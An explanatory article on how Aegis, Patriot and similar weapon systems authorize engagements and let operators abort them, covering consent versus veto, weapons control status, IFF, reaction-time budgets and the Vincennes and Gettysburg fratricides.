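# How Fielded Weapon Systems Authorize Engagements and Let Operators Abort Them

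## How an engagement is authorized and how it can be stopped

Some weapons in service can find a target, classify it as hostile and attack it with very little human help. The U.S. Navy's Aegis system links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and the U.S. Army's Patriot system does a similar job from trucks on land. Loitering munitions are small armed drones that circle over an area and then dive on a target. Ships and bases also have fast-firing guns and counter-drone weapons to defend against close threats.

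Much of this automation exists because crews have so little time to respond to an incoming missile, but acting that quickly also carries risks. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew, as Bertuccelli recounts in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004), a set of MIT course slides. Armed forces therefore use standing orders, switches and procedures to determine who may authorize an attack and who can stop it.

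An engagement is an attack on one target or one group of targets, from the decision to fire until the weapon hits or misses, or somebody stops the attack. Engagement authorization is the human act or preset rule that permits the attack. An abort is any action that stops the engagement after authorization, whether before or after launch.

### One missile, step by step

The U.S. Army's manual on air and missile defense (2020) divides the defender's work into surveillance, detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapons assignment, engagement, and assessment. The other services use different words for much the same actions, which a warship would also take against a sea-skimming cruise missile. Dividing the work slightly more finely shows where a person or a rule can make the decision.

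| Step | What a person can do | What a preset rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Point the radar, switch it on or off | Keep or discard an echo by its strength and speed |
| Track | Drop or merge doubtful tracks | Join successive echoes into one moving track |
| Identify | Assign or change the label "friendly" or "hostile" | Label the track by its radio reply, height, speed or route |
| Select | Pick the track to attack | Rank tracks by predicted impact and pair one with a launcher |
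| Authorize | Approve this one engagement | Permit every engagement that meets set conditions |
| Launch | Press the fire button | Fire at the computed moment |
| Guide | Steer the weapon or order its destruction | Steer by radar or by the weapon's own seeker |
| Assess | Judge the result and decide whether to fire again | Fire again if the track continues |

An error early in the sequence carries through to the end. If an operator mislabels an airliner as hostile, every later step can work correctly and the result is still an unintended engagement. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack.

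Weapons differ most after launch. A Patriot missile may need support from its ground radar while it flies. A Stinger, a small missile that a soldier can fire from the shoulder, guides itself to the target, and the operator cannot abort its flight.

When a shot is assessed depends on the method of fire. In what the Army calls shoot-look-shoot, the crew or the system checks the result of the first shot before firing a second. In a ripple, two or more missiles launch at set intervals, and in a salvo they launch almost together. With either method, a single authorization can release a second missile before anyone knows the result of the first.

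### Rules of engagement, weapons control status and IFF

Commanders decide most of what a crew may do about a missile long before it appears. Rules of engagement are the directives that set out when forces may start or continue fighting. In U.S. air defense, the joint force commander approves them for the whole theater. The rules also establish who holds engagement authority, the right to decide on an engagement. Commanders can set a different level of authority for each kind of threat, for example a senior headquarters for aircraft and a single team for small drones.

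Weapons control status, the part of these rules that crews encounter most often, is a standing order with three settings. Under weapons hold, a crew may fire only in self-defense or on the order of a proper higher authority. Under weapons tight, the normal status, it may fire only on targets that are hostile under the rules of engagement. Under weapons free, it may fire on anything it has not positively identified as friendly. The right of self-defense applies under all three. Commanders can apply a status to a weapon, a block of airspace or a type of aircraft.

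Operators may not fire on an unidentified aircraft under weapons tight, but they may under weapons free.

Much therefore depends on identification friend or foe (IFF). The crew's equipment sends a coded radio challenge, and the transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because the transponder may have failed or may hold the wrong codes, or the aircraft may be civilian and outside the military system. Yet the U.S. Army gives the lack of an appropriate friendly code as one example of grounds for declaring an aircraft hostile. Where commanders adopt that criterion, crews may fire on a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder even under weapons tight.

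Besides using IFF, crews can look at the track's flight history, ask a radar aircraft's crew, or check whether the track keeps to a height, heading and time that the airspace plan reserves for friendly aircraft. Ballistic missiles are easier to identify because few other objects follow a similar path, and the Army recommends basing the rules for them on trajectory.

### Consent and veto

Weapon systems authorize engagements in two basic ways. They either require consent, firing only after a person approves that engagement, or allow a veto, firing unless a person stops them in time. Bertuccelli uses the older terms "management by consent" and "management by exception" and matches them to Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes.

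If the operator is distracted or a radio link drops, a weapon that requires consent will not fire, while one that fires unless vetoed will. Which failure is worse depends on what the weapon guards. Bertuccelli estimated that a missed ballistic missile could kill thousands of people and a mistaken launch at a friendly aircraft fewer than ten, and suggested that this imbalance might help explain why Patriot crews kept using automatic mode despite known radar problems. The comparison holds when the missile threatens a city and the friendly aircraft is a warplane. It seems weaker when airliners are nearby, because they carry more people. It also leaves out how often each mistake can occur, since on some days every aircraft on the screen may be friendly.

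The choice between consent and veto also arises between a headquarters and its batteries. Under what the Army calls centralized control, a battery must ask a higher echelon before each engagement, which is consent. Under decentralized control, the higher echelon watches and steps in only when needed, which is close to a veto. So a crew may approve every shot itself while its headquarters holds only a veto. The Army also uses the term "autonomous operations" for a crew that has lost all contact with headquarters and fights on under its last orders, not for a weapon that selects its own targets.

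In public debate, "human in the loop" usually stands for consent and "human on the loop" for a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lines these phrases up with three classes of weapon in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the policy better known as Directive 3000.09:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that its makers intend to engage only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected ("in the loop").
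- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets itself, but its design lets operators intervene and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs ("on the loop").
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator ("out of the loop", if nobody supervises it).

The match is loose because the directive counts operator-supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones and classifies weapons by who selects the target, not by who can still stop the weapon. A fire-and-forget missile can therefore be semi-autonomous if an operator chose its target, even though no one can stop it after launch.

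A weapon's hardware does not determine its class either. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security) gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target. By that account, the military operates a potentially autonomous weapon under consent.

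### Ways to stop an engagement, in order of time

*Multiservice Brevity Codes*, the U.S. list of standard radio words, defines "abort" as a call to cease an action, attack, event or mission. The word covers very different physical acts, and the later in an engagement they occur, the more has already happened that can't be reversed.

1. Withholding approval. This is strictly a refusal, since no authorization exists yet, and it is possible only under consent. Nothing leaves the launcher. The person cannot win back the seconds spent hesitating.
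2. Holding fire. A commander orders crews to stop shooting. The order works only on crews that receive it, and it cannot bring back a missile that has no means of taking commands.
3. Setting a firing inhibit, a switch or circuit that blocks launch whatever the targeting software has computed. It blocks wanted shots along with unwanted ones and has no effect on a missile already in the air.
4. Cancelling a queued engagement. The operator removes one target from the pending shots and leaves the rest. Any shots that the system has already fired under the same mistaken rule stand, and if the rule stays in force the system may queue the target again.
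5. Ending guidance or destroying the missile in flight. The crew cuts off radar support or sends a destruct command. The missile is gone, the launch has given away the launcher's position, and the wreckage has to fall somewhere.
6. Waving off a munition. The operator of a loitering munition breaks off its dive and sends it back to circling. This takes a working radio link and enough height to pull up. It also leaves an armed drone in the air with nowhere settled to go.
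7. Shutting the system down. A crew can do this at any point, but it is a last resort because it ends every engagement that depends on the system and leaves the unit undefended until the restart. It cannot recall a weapon that homes on its own.

In the U.S. Army, the wording of an order can decide what happens to a missile in flight. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, and it requires crews to keep missiles already in flight from hitting, if that is technically possible. "Cease fire" stops the firing sequence against a target but lets missiles in flight continue. It is normally used to keep two units from shooting at the same target, and it is the wrong order if a controller discovers that the target is friendly. A third order, "engage hold", applies only to Patriot and to THAAD, the Army's high-altitude missile defense system. It blocks automatic engagement of one specified target and does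 not affect missiles in flight.

A firing inhibit can be as simple as a key. In June 2025, Patriot crews defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles, and TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History* quotes General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on how they prepared. He said the crew outside "turns a key and relinquishes control of those missiles" to a lieutenant in the control vehicle. Until then, the lieutenant presumably could not launch one. Caine said the crew would have about two minutes once the attack came.

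### The time budget for a veto

Whether two minutes is long or short depends on a subtraction:

*spare time = time to impact − interceptor's flight time − system delay − time a person needs to decide*

All four are in seconds, and time is counted from detection. System delay covers forming a track, assigning a weapon and readying it. For Patriot against a ballistic missile, Bertuccelli gives rough figures of 20 seconds to gather launch warnings, 10 to 60 for the crew to verify and identify, and 20 to choose a launcher and load data into the missile. The total is 50 to 100 seconds. Iraq's Al Samoud missile flies for three to four minutes, which leaves 80 to 190 seconds, and the interceptor's own flight has to fit within that time.

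Public sources don't support estimates much better than these. The standing orders, the control statuses, the directive and several accident investigations are public. Governments generally keep secret the rules of engagement for a particular operation, the IFF codes, the exact thresholds in the firing logic, and the true reaction times and interceptor performance. The Congressional Research Service also notes that senior defense officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. The inputs that follow are therefore illustrative and describe no real system.

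The first case is a sea-skimming missile, which the curve of the earth hides until late. A radar at height *h* has a horizon at √(2 × 4/3 × 6,371 km × *h*), where the factor 4/3 accounts for air bending radio waves. The target's own height adds a second distance, calculated with the same formula. For an antenna 30 meters up and a missile at 5 meters, RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection* (2026) gives 22.6 km plus 9.2 km, or 31.8 km in all. This example assumes that the ship must hit the missile at least 3 km away so that the wreckage does not strike the ship. The Army calls such a distance the keep-out range, and time to impact then means time to that point. The example also assumes that the interceptor averages 600 meters per second, so it takes 5 seconds to fly 3 km, and that the system delay is 10 seconds.

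A rough allowance for the human decision is 15 seconds. In a 2024 television interview, Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS *Mason* in the Red Sea, said he could see incoming ballistic missiles one to two minutes out and had 9 to 15 seconds to choose what to do (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). The 9 to 15 seconds is the time available to a captain, however, and a careful decision may need more.

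A slow drone flies at 50 meters per second, and the defenders want to stop it 1 km away. Their small interceptor covers that kilometer in 5 seconds. The operator spends 30 seconds looking at a camera image before deciding whether to engage.

| Threat | Time to keep-out range | Interceptor flight | System delay | Decision | Spare time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skimmer at 300 m/s, detected at 31.8 km | 96 s | 5 s | 10 s | 15 s | 66 s |
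| Skimmer at 900 m/s, detected at 31.8 km | 32 s | 5 s | 10 s | 15 s | 2 s |
| Skimmer at 900 m/s, detected at 20 km | 19 s | 5 s | 10 s | 15 s | −11 s |
| Drone at 50 m/s, detected at 10 km | 180 s | 5 s | 10 s | 30 s | 135 s |
| Drone at 50 m/s, detected at 2 km | 20 s | 5 s | 10 s | 30 s | −25 s |

Against the slower skimmer, consent is practicable, and there is even time to look at the result and fire again. At 900 meters per second consent survives on paper with two seconds in hand, which a single repeated IFF challenge could use up. A second shot is out of the question: allowing 5 seconds to assess the first, the first interceptor would have to leave about 2 seconds after detection, well before the system is ready. (The subtraction treats the steps as strictly one after another. Crews can start thinking while the system is still tracking, which recovers a few seconds.)

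If detection comes at 20 km, as it might well with sea clutter or a small radar echo, spare time is negative and the ship fires too late under consent. It fires in time under a veto, but the operator has too little time to decide. The operator sees a usable track 10 seconds after detection, the interceptor must leave about 4 seconds later, and it hits 5 seconds after that. Even if the interceptor accepts a destruct command, the operator has about 9 seconds for a 15-second decision. The system therefore has to fire on a rule that somebody approved beforehand, and people exercise nearly all their judgment when they approve that rule. Ousborne, an engineer at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, reached a similar view in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993). Because warning times were shrinking, Ousborne wanted operators to manage their weapons through "preestablished doctrine"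 rather than try to react to each threat in real time.

The U.S. Army holds that engagements of small, slow drones and of rockets cannot wait for approval to pass through the chain of command, and it delegates authority for them to the lowest level that the rules allow. A slow drone seems to leave enough time to telephone a headquarters, but one likely reason for including drones is late detection. As the last row shows, a small drone that appears from behind a building 2 km away leaves as little time to respond as a supersonic missile.

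A large number of attackers can also overwhelm a system that requires an operator's consent for each engagement. In the 10 km case, 165 seconds remain for decisions after subtracting the interceptor's flight time and the system delay. One operator who spends 30 seconds on each drone can clear five of them, and the sixth gets through. Adding operators would help, as would letting one operator approve the whole group in a single decision. But with group approval the operator would not have checked each drone, so a friendly drone flying home among the attackers would be shot down with them.

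## Aegis: firing rules set in advance and the ways to block them

The captain of an Aegis ship can store rules in advance that launch interceptors at any target fitting a description, for use when a missile leaves too little time for a person to respond. The Navy developed Aegis from studies that began in the late 1960s, when it wanted a defense against a more severe anti-ship missile threat. It proved the concept by firing live missiles from a development model at sea, then first deployed the system in 1983 on a new class of cruiser (Young, 1992, *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*). The Navy's destroyers now carry it too.

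### Doctrine statements

Two computer programs handle most of the steps in an Aegis engagement. The command-and-decision element keeps the ship's list of tracks, assigns each an identity, ranks the threats and orders engagements. The weapons control element carries out each order. It calculates when a missile could reach the target, schedules the launch and reserves an illuminator, a radar dish that points a beam at the target so that the missile can home in on the reflection. The crew runs both programs from consoles in the ship's combat information center.

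Operators control these programs and the radar's program through doctrine statements. *Fire Control Systems*, an older Navy training text, explains that the statements define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. The action can be a launch or something milder, such as labeling a track. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) gives a principle for deciding how much to automate in a related system for aircraft carriers and amphibious ships: the more damage a mistaken action could do, the rarer the mistake has to be. For example, pointing an illuminator at the wrong track matters much less than firing at it.

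The Navy keeps the real firing statements secret. An invented one, with distances in nautical miles (1.85 km) and speeds in knots (1.85 km per hour), might look like this:

> IF the track is within 20 nautical miles of the ship
> AND it is flying faster than 450 knots
> AND it is below 1,000 feet
> AND its heading will take it within 2 nautical miles of the ship
> AND it has returned no valid friendly IFF reply
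> THEN fire two missiles at it.

Here is how it would treat two tracks:

| Condition | Sea-skimming missile | Friendly fighter flying home low |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 nautical miles | 16: met | 18: met |
| Faster than 450 knots | 560: met | 480: met |
| Below 1,000 feet | 30: met | 800: met |
| Will pass within 2 nautical miles | 0.2: met | 1.5: met |
| No valid friendly reply | No reply: met | Valid reply: not met |
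| Result | Two missiles launch | No launch |

The fighter meets four of the five conditions, so only its IFF reply protects it. If its transponder or the ship's own IFF equipment fails, the ship fires on it. An airliner can't give the military reply, and under this statement its height keeps it safe. The captain could add a condition that exempts a corridor for returning aircraft, but then an enemy missile flying along the corridor would be exempt too.

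### Four modes, from manual to auto-special

Whether a matching track leads to a launch depends on the mode Aegis is in. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst who helped draft the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, visited the Navy's Aegis training center for his book *Army of None* (2018) and described four modes.

| Mode | Who acts | Default | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | An operator selects the track, orders the engagement and fires | Hold | Nothing launches |
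| Semi-auto | The system prepares a firing solution and a person decides whether to use it | Hold | Nothing launches |
| Auto SM | The system does more of the preparation, but a person must still act to fire | Hold | Nothing launches |
| Auto-special | The system fires on any track that meets the active statement | Fire | The missile launches |

Despite its name, Auto SM (for Standard Missile, the ship's main interceptor) still requires consent to fire, and mainly saves preparation time. Auto-special is the only mode in which the system fires unless the operator vetoes it.

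The case for auto-special is strongest when a ship needs several shots at each incoming missile. Prengaman and colleagues calculate the chance of stopping a whole raid as

*P = [1 − (1 − p)^M]^N*

where *p* is the chance that one engagement stops one missile, *M* is the number of engagements the ship can fit in against each missile, and *N* is the number of missiles. Suppose that *p* is 0.8 and four missiles are coming. With three engagements per missile, the ship stops them all about 97 percent of the time. With two, the figure is 85 percent, and with one it is 41 percent. So if waiting for approval uses up the time for one of three engagements, the risk that at least one missile gets through rises from about 3 percent to 15 percent. The formula assumes that each engagement succeeds or fails independently, which would not hold if, for instance, one radar fault spoiled them all. (Phalanx,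 a fast-firing gun, is the last layer if the missiles miss.)

The same engineers wrote that automatic fire carried the risk of a false engagement "with little or no time for intervention". They also expected that a crew that saw its system react to false tracks would lose confidence in it and might stop using the automatic modes.

### Who can switch on automatic fire, and what can block it

According to Scharre, crews prepare and test their doctrine statements in advance, and the captain approves them. The captain can then activate those that suit the threat. A captain can also delegate the authority to fire to the tactical action officer, who fights the ship from the combat information center when the captain is elsewhere. A ship's battle orders, which the Navy does not publish, specify who may activate which statement.

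Even with a statement active, the ship's weapons can fire only when a key-operated firing inhibit switch is set to green, according to Scharre. Setting the switch to red physically disconnects the weapons. Like any firing inhibit, this blocks wanted shots as well as unwanted ones.

The Navy has long combined such physical blocks with procedures. A 1990s training slide for surface ships, the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapon Posture 1*, describes a state in which the crew has installed the firing devices and the commander may allow automatic tracking and engagement. According to its notes, no weapon can fire even then until operators take some further action. A companion slide, *Ship Systems Configuration*, puts a "tactical" posture above this one for heightened readiness. A fleet can therefore keep its ships nearly ready to fire automatically without letting them fire, but responding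 to an attack then takes a few seconds longer.

Operators can cancel an engagement against one track or deactivate the statement that produced it, and a higher commander can order the ship to hold fire. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, also describes an automatic check in his Station HYPO essay *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Before any missile launch, the system challenges the target with Mode 5, the encrypted military form of IFF, and a positive friendly reply blocks the shot. If the reply never reaches the weapon system, the ship loses this automatic block and the operator loses the best evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

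Much less is public about stopping a missile after launch. The SM-2, the usual Aegis missile against aircraft and cruise missiles, takes course corrections from the ship during flight. In the final seconds, most versions home on radar energy that the ship's illuminator reflects off the target, so the crew could in principle make the missile miss by turning the illuminator off. The newer SM-6 has its own radar, so it may still hit if the ship cuts off support late in the flight.

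An Aegis ship can make at least one kind of its own missiles self-destruct in flight. In a June 2017 test of the SM-3, which intercepts ballistic missiles, a sailor mistakenly marked the target as friendly. CSIS Missile Defense Project's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* reports that this label triggered the interceptor's self-destruct sequence. Correctly marking a target as friendly could therefore stop a mistaken engagement. But no public source shows that relabeling a target has the same effect on an SM-2. The crew may also have less time to relabel it, because an SM-3 flies for minutes, while an SM-2 fired at a nearby aircraft may fly for less than half a minute.

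### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser hit the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The U.S. military's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the decision from the ship's data tapes and found that Aegis had worked as designed.

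The airliner was sending a civilian IFF code, but an operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Most likely, the operator's IFF equipment was still set to the range of the airport and picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. Crew members then told Captain Will Rogers that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed as it approached, but the tapes show it climbing steadily at about 380 knots. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a small numerical screen and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

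Someone in the room called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged this. The ship broadcast warnings on distress frequencies and got no answer. Rogers told a higher headquarters that the ship would fire unless the aircraft turned away, and the headquarters agreed. Rogers turned the firing key about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat. The missiles took about 20 seconds to arrive. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had also been watching the aircraft and had judged that it was no threat.

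Every safeguard that depends on consent was in place. A person had to approve the shot and did so after asking a superior, but the approval was based on false information about the aircraft. The computer had the correct altitude and speed throughout. If the invented statement above had been active, it would not have fired at the altitude and speed recorded on the tapes, because the airliner was too slow and far too high.

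That does not make automatic fire safer in general. A statement written to stop F-14s would need a much higher ceiling than 1,000 feet, and an airliner, like an Iranian fighter, gives no friendly military reply. Under such a statement, the computer might have fired on the airliner without misreading anything.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the second case, some of the information reaching the crew was faulty. Shortly before midnight UTC on December 21, 2024 (December 22 in the Red Sea), the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. It destroyed one and narrowly missed the other. All four aviators survived. The Navy published a redacted investigation a year later. Its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little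 training together, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the carrier's group of ships.

*Gettysburg* was in charge of air and missile defense for the whole group but had sailed with it on only seven of the previous 45 days. Planners had also cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser took no part in planning that night's strike on Houthi forces in Yemen. Its crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, but these left out the plan for the defending fighters, according to the investigation as recounted in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026).

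The Houthis answered the strike with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. Commanders sent some of the strike jets to help intercept them, which surprised the captain of the cruiser *Gettysburg*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's Link 16, a data network on which aircraft send their own identity and position, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. UTC. By late evening, people watching the ship's screens believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, but the radar plane, the last fighters on patrol and the jets serving as tankers were still in the air.

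The cruiser's IFF was in worse condition. Shukla notes that the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shootdown. Five more failures and resets occurred in the final five hours, and nobody reported them up the chain of command. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch changed while the jets were on their way back, and the incoming operators did not know about the fault. At about the same time, the crew reduced the main radar's coverage so that the ship's helicopter could land safely, and the radar plane overhead was also having radar trouble. The returning jets appeared as unknown contacts, and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles.

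In Shukla's reconstruction of the last minutes, the ship detected two incoming tracks at 11:23 p.m. UTC. The captain, the tactical action officer and the officer running the ship's air defense were the three people involved in the decision. At 11:24 the ship's crew announced by radio that they were engaging and fired the first missile in what they took to be self-defense. About 40 seconds later they fired a second missile at the other jet. (Air Force Times puts the two shots between 11:25 and 11:26.) The lead jet was at 2,000 feet and 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier to land. The jet's crew saw the launch, assumed the missile was meant for a drone or a cruise missile, and ejected when it turned toward them. *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

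Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigation found sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the attack. Eyer's essay, written from unnamed sources before the Navy published its findings, gives details consistent with this. One operator on the cruiser received a friendly Mode 5 reply from the jet before the radar lost it. Another recognized the jet by its radar emissions but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defense circuit that the aircraft was friendly but did not insist.

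Eyer blames the command-and-decision software for delaying Link 16 position reports, electronic warfare reports and Mode 5 replies. The Navy has not gone that far in public, but TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that officials confirmed in December 2025 that the fault in the link between IFF and Aegis also affected other ships. The investigation still found the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available aboard, as quoted by Task & Purpose.

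The group ran its air defense by "command by negation", under which subordinate commanders act on their own unless a superior stops them. After the first launch, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, the officer on the admiral's staff who follows the fighting, gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. The second missile launched in the first of those minutes. TWZ adds that *Gettysburg* missed or ignored calls to cease fire. The investigation concluded that the admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet. To do that, someone would have had to understand the mistake and get an order through in about 40 seconds.

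Accounts differ on what happened to the second missile. In December 2024, The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* relayed a Fox News report that the Navy was looking into whether someone had shut off the missile's guidance. The Washington Times later wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact". The jet's crew told investigators that they accelerated to evade the missile and saw its motor burn out. They said they felt the aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them, before it exploded in the water.

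The burned-out motor is weak evidence either way, because these missiles normally coast for the last part of their flight. The aviators could not have seen whether the ship had cut its illuminator, since an unguided missile would also have flown past. But none of the accounts names a person who ordered an abort, and the silence from the admiral's staff makes an order from them unlikely. Evasion or an ordinary miss seems a better explanation than an abort.

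The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and begun 15 training initiatives, officials told TWZ and other outlets. They described software repairs and retraining but no AI aid for Aegis crews, and Shukla's August 2026 analysis mentions none either. The repairs concern whether correct information reaches the existing crews and rules.

### How much a captain decides in advance

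Both ships fired because a captain approved the shot, so neither case is evidence of a doctrine statement choosing the wrong target. The two cases also make consent at the moment of firing look like a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Authorizing fire in advance has some advantages. Each condition in a statement is written down, so other officers can question the numbers before anyone is in danger. The crew can also run the statement against recorded traffic, including airliners and its own aircraft, to see what the ship would have fired on, which nobody can do with a captain's judgment under attack.

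Written limits also require a crew to compare the track's speed and altitude with set numbers, a step that a frightened crew may otherwise skip. *Gettysburg*'s lead target was flying at 300 knots and 2,000 feet, too slow and too high to meet the invented statement. The Navy's real statements may have looser limits that the target would have met. But an officer who had to check the track against any such list would at least have had to explain why a supposed missile was so slow.

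A captain who approves the invented statement also makes three assumptions that it doesn't list: that the IFF works, that the crew knows when its own aircraft are coming back, and that no helicopter is hovering near the launchers. On *Gettysburg*, all three assumptions failed on the same night. The ship fired the first missile while its helicopter was landing. Nobody had warned the helicopter's crew, and the launch flared in their night-vision goggles. The ship fired the second missile while the helicopter was still close by.

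Some of these assumptions could become conditions. For example, the Navy could require crews to deactivate a statement whenever the IFF fails. On *Gettysburg*, though, the operators on watch didn't know it had failed. An automatic self-test might have missed some of the faults too, because equipment can pass a basic test while producing the symptoms seen there, which included stale replies and replies that didn't match the tracks on the shared network. A longer list of conditions also creates more ways for Aegis to fail to engage a real missile.

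Rehearsal has the same weakness. It helps only if crews practice with the units they will fight beside, and *Gettysburg*'s crew had hardly done so. A captain who tests a statement against a predictable schedule of departures and returns learns little about how it will work on a night when commanders reassign strike aircraft as interceptors halfway through.

Advance authorization is a real human decision, but it applies to a category of tracks and becomes weaker the longer it stays in effect. When a captain knows where the friendly aircraft are and activates a statement for two minutes against a raid already on the radar, the decision is close to approving each shot. A statement left active overnight and through a change of watch can trigger firing under conditions the captain never considered, and the people who can stop it may not know the assumptions behind it.

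## Patriot: semi-automatic and automatic engagement

A Patriot battery's equipment is spread over about a square kilometer, whereas an Aegis captain has the radar, missiles and advisers aboard one ship. The battery also shares its decisions with distant headquarters, so a missing radio can change who authorizes a shot. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless the crew intervenes. In 2003, poor communications, unreliable identification and heavy trust in automation contributed to the deaths of three allied aircrew.

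### From the radar to the Air Force

A Patriot battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted cabin, the engagement control station. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes the cabin as the only staffed part of the battery during an air battle. The crew runs the radar and launchers remotely. One person looks after the radios and two sit at consoles. In Bertuccelli's summary, the tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides on engagements, while the tactical control assistant helps with the tracks and fires the missile.

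Up to six batteries report to a second cabin at battalion headquarters, which has no radar. A tactical director and an assistant there see the tracks from every battery, and their computer merges reports of the same aircraft. If one battery labels a track friendly and another labels it unknown, the computer or the director resolves the conflict and sends the answer to both. A battery that has just detected an aircraft can therefore learn that its neighbor identified it minutes earlier.

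The battalion operates under an Army air defense brigade and an Air Force control center. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System* lists three circuits between brigade and battalion: a data link, a voice line for the tactical directors to discuss identification, and a voice line for their assistants to discuss engagements. The battalion's tactical director could therefore hear that a track is friendly at the same moment the assistant receives an order to fire on it.

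Patriot units belong to the Army but work under the Air Force's operational control, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes a British inquiry, reports that an air operations center in Saudi Arabia under a U.S. Air Force general had tactical control of all air defense in the Iraq war.

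A battery that loses contact with its battalion can still exchange tracks directly with other batteries. If it loses contact with them too, it keeps its last orders and its right of self-defense, but its crew no longer receives other units' information about the aircraft overhead. Under the 2003 rules, a battery could fire on its own authority at an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar signals, because the battery had only one radar and might lose it while waiting for permission.

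### Labels, points and the firing queue

In both modes, the software has to label a track before engaging it. In the automatic identification mode that the Army preferred, it scores each track every few seconds. A valid reply in Mode 4, the encrypted IFF of the time, makes the track a "true friend" at once. Without one, the track gains points for friendly behavior, such as keeping to a safe-passage corridor, and loses them for hostile behavior, such as entering a prohibited area, popping up suddenly or jamming. The software uses the total to label the track a friend, an assumed friend, an unknown or a hostile.

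The Army keeps the point values secret, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose being in the corridor adds 50 points, a missing IFF reply subtracts 30, and a sudden pop-up subtracts 20. A track is classified as an assumed friend at +20 or above and as hostile at −50 or below. A friendly jet with a dead transponder scores +20 inside the corridor and is an assumed friend. Outside the corridor it scores −30 and is unknown. If it also climbs into view from behind a ridge, it scores −50 and is classified as hostile. The real software has three sets of points, for peacetime, rising tension and war, so the same flight could be classified differently once fighting starts.

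The software then applies the weapons control status to these labels much as a crew would. It never attacks tracks labeled as friends, attacks unknowns only under weapons free, and attacks hostiles under weapons free or weapons tight. Under weapons hold it attacks nothing automatically, but an operator can still fire on a hostile track manually. Commanders can therefore protect refueling aircraft by putting the airspace around them under weapons hold.

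For each track that passes, the software calculates how long the crew can still wait:

*time left to launch = time for the target to reach the defended place − interceptor's flight time*

An aircraft 60 km away and flying at 250 meters per second arrives in 240 seconds. If the interceptor needs 50 seconds to reach it, the crew has 190 seconds left to launch. At zero the crew must fire immediately, and a negative figure means the target may arrive before it can be intercepted. The software queues targets by this figure and the importance of the threatened place. Some threats don't need to be intercepted at all; in 2003, U.S. forces let six Iraqi missiles fall because of where they were going to land, a Central Command spokesperson said in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

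### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

The two modes share everything up to the queue.

| Step | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Detect, track and identify | The software does this, and the crew can change a label | The same |
| Rank | The software builds the queue | The same |
| Select | The assistant picks a target, usually the first in the queue | The software takes the first target, or a lower one if it cannot engage the first yet |
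| Authorize | The assistant presses the engage button | The crew has already done so, through the mode and settings it chose |
| Launch and guide | The computers do this | The same |
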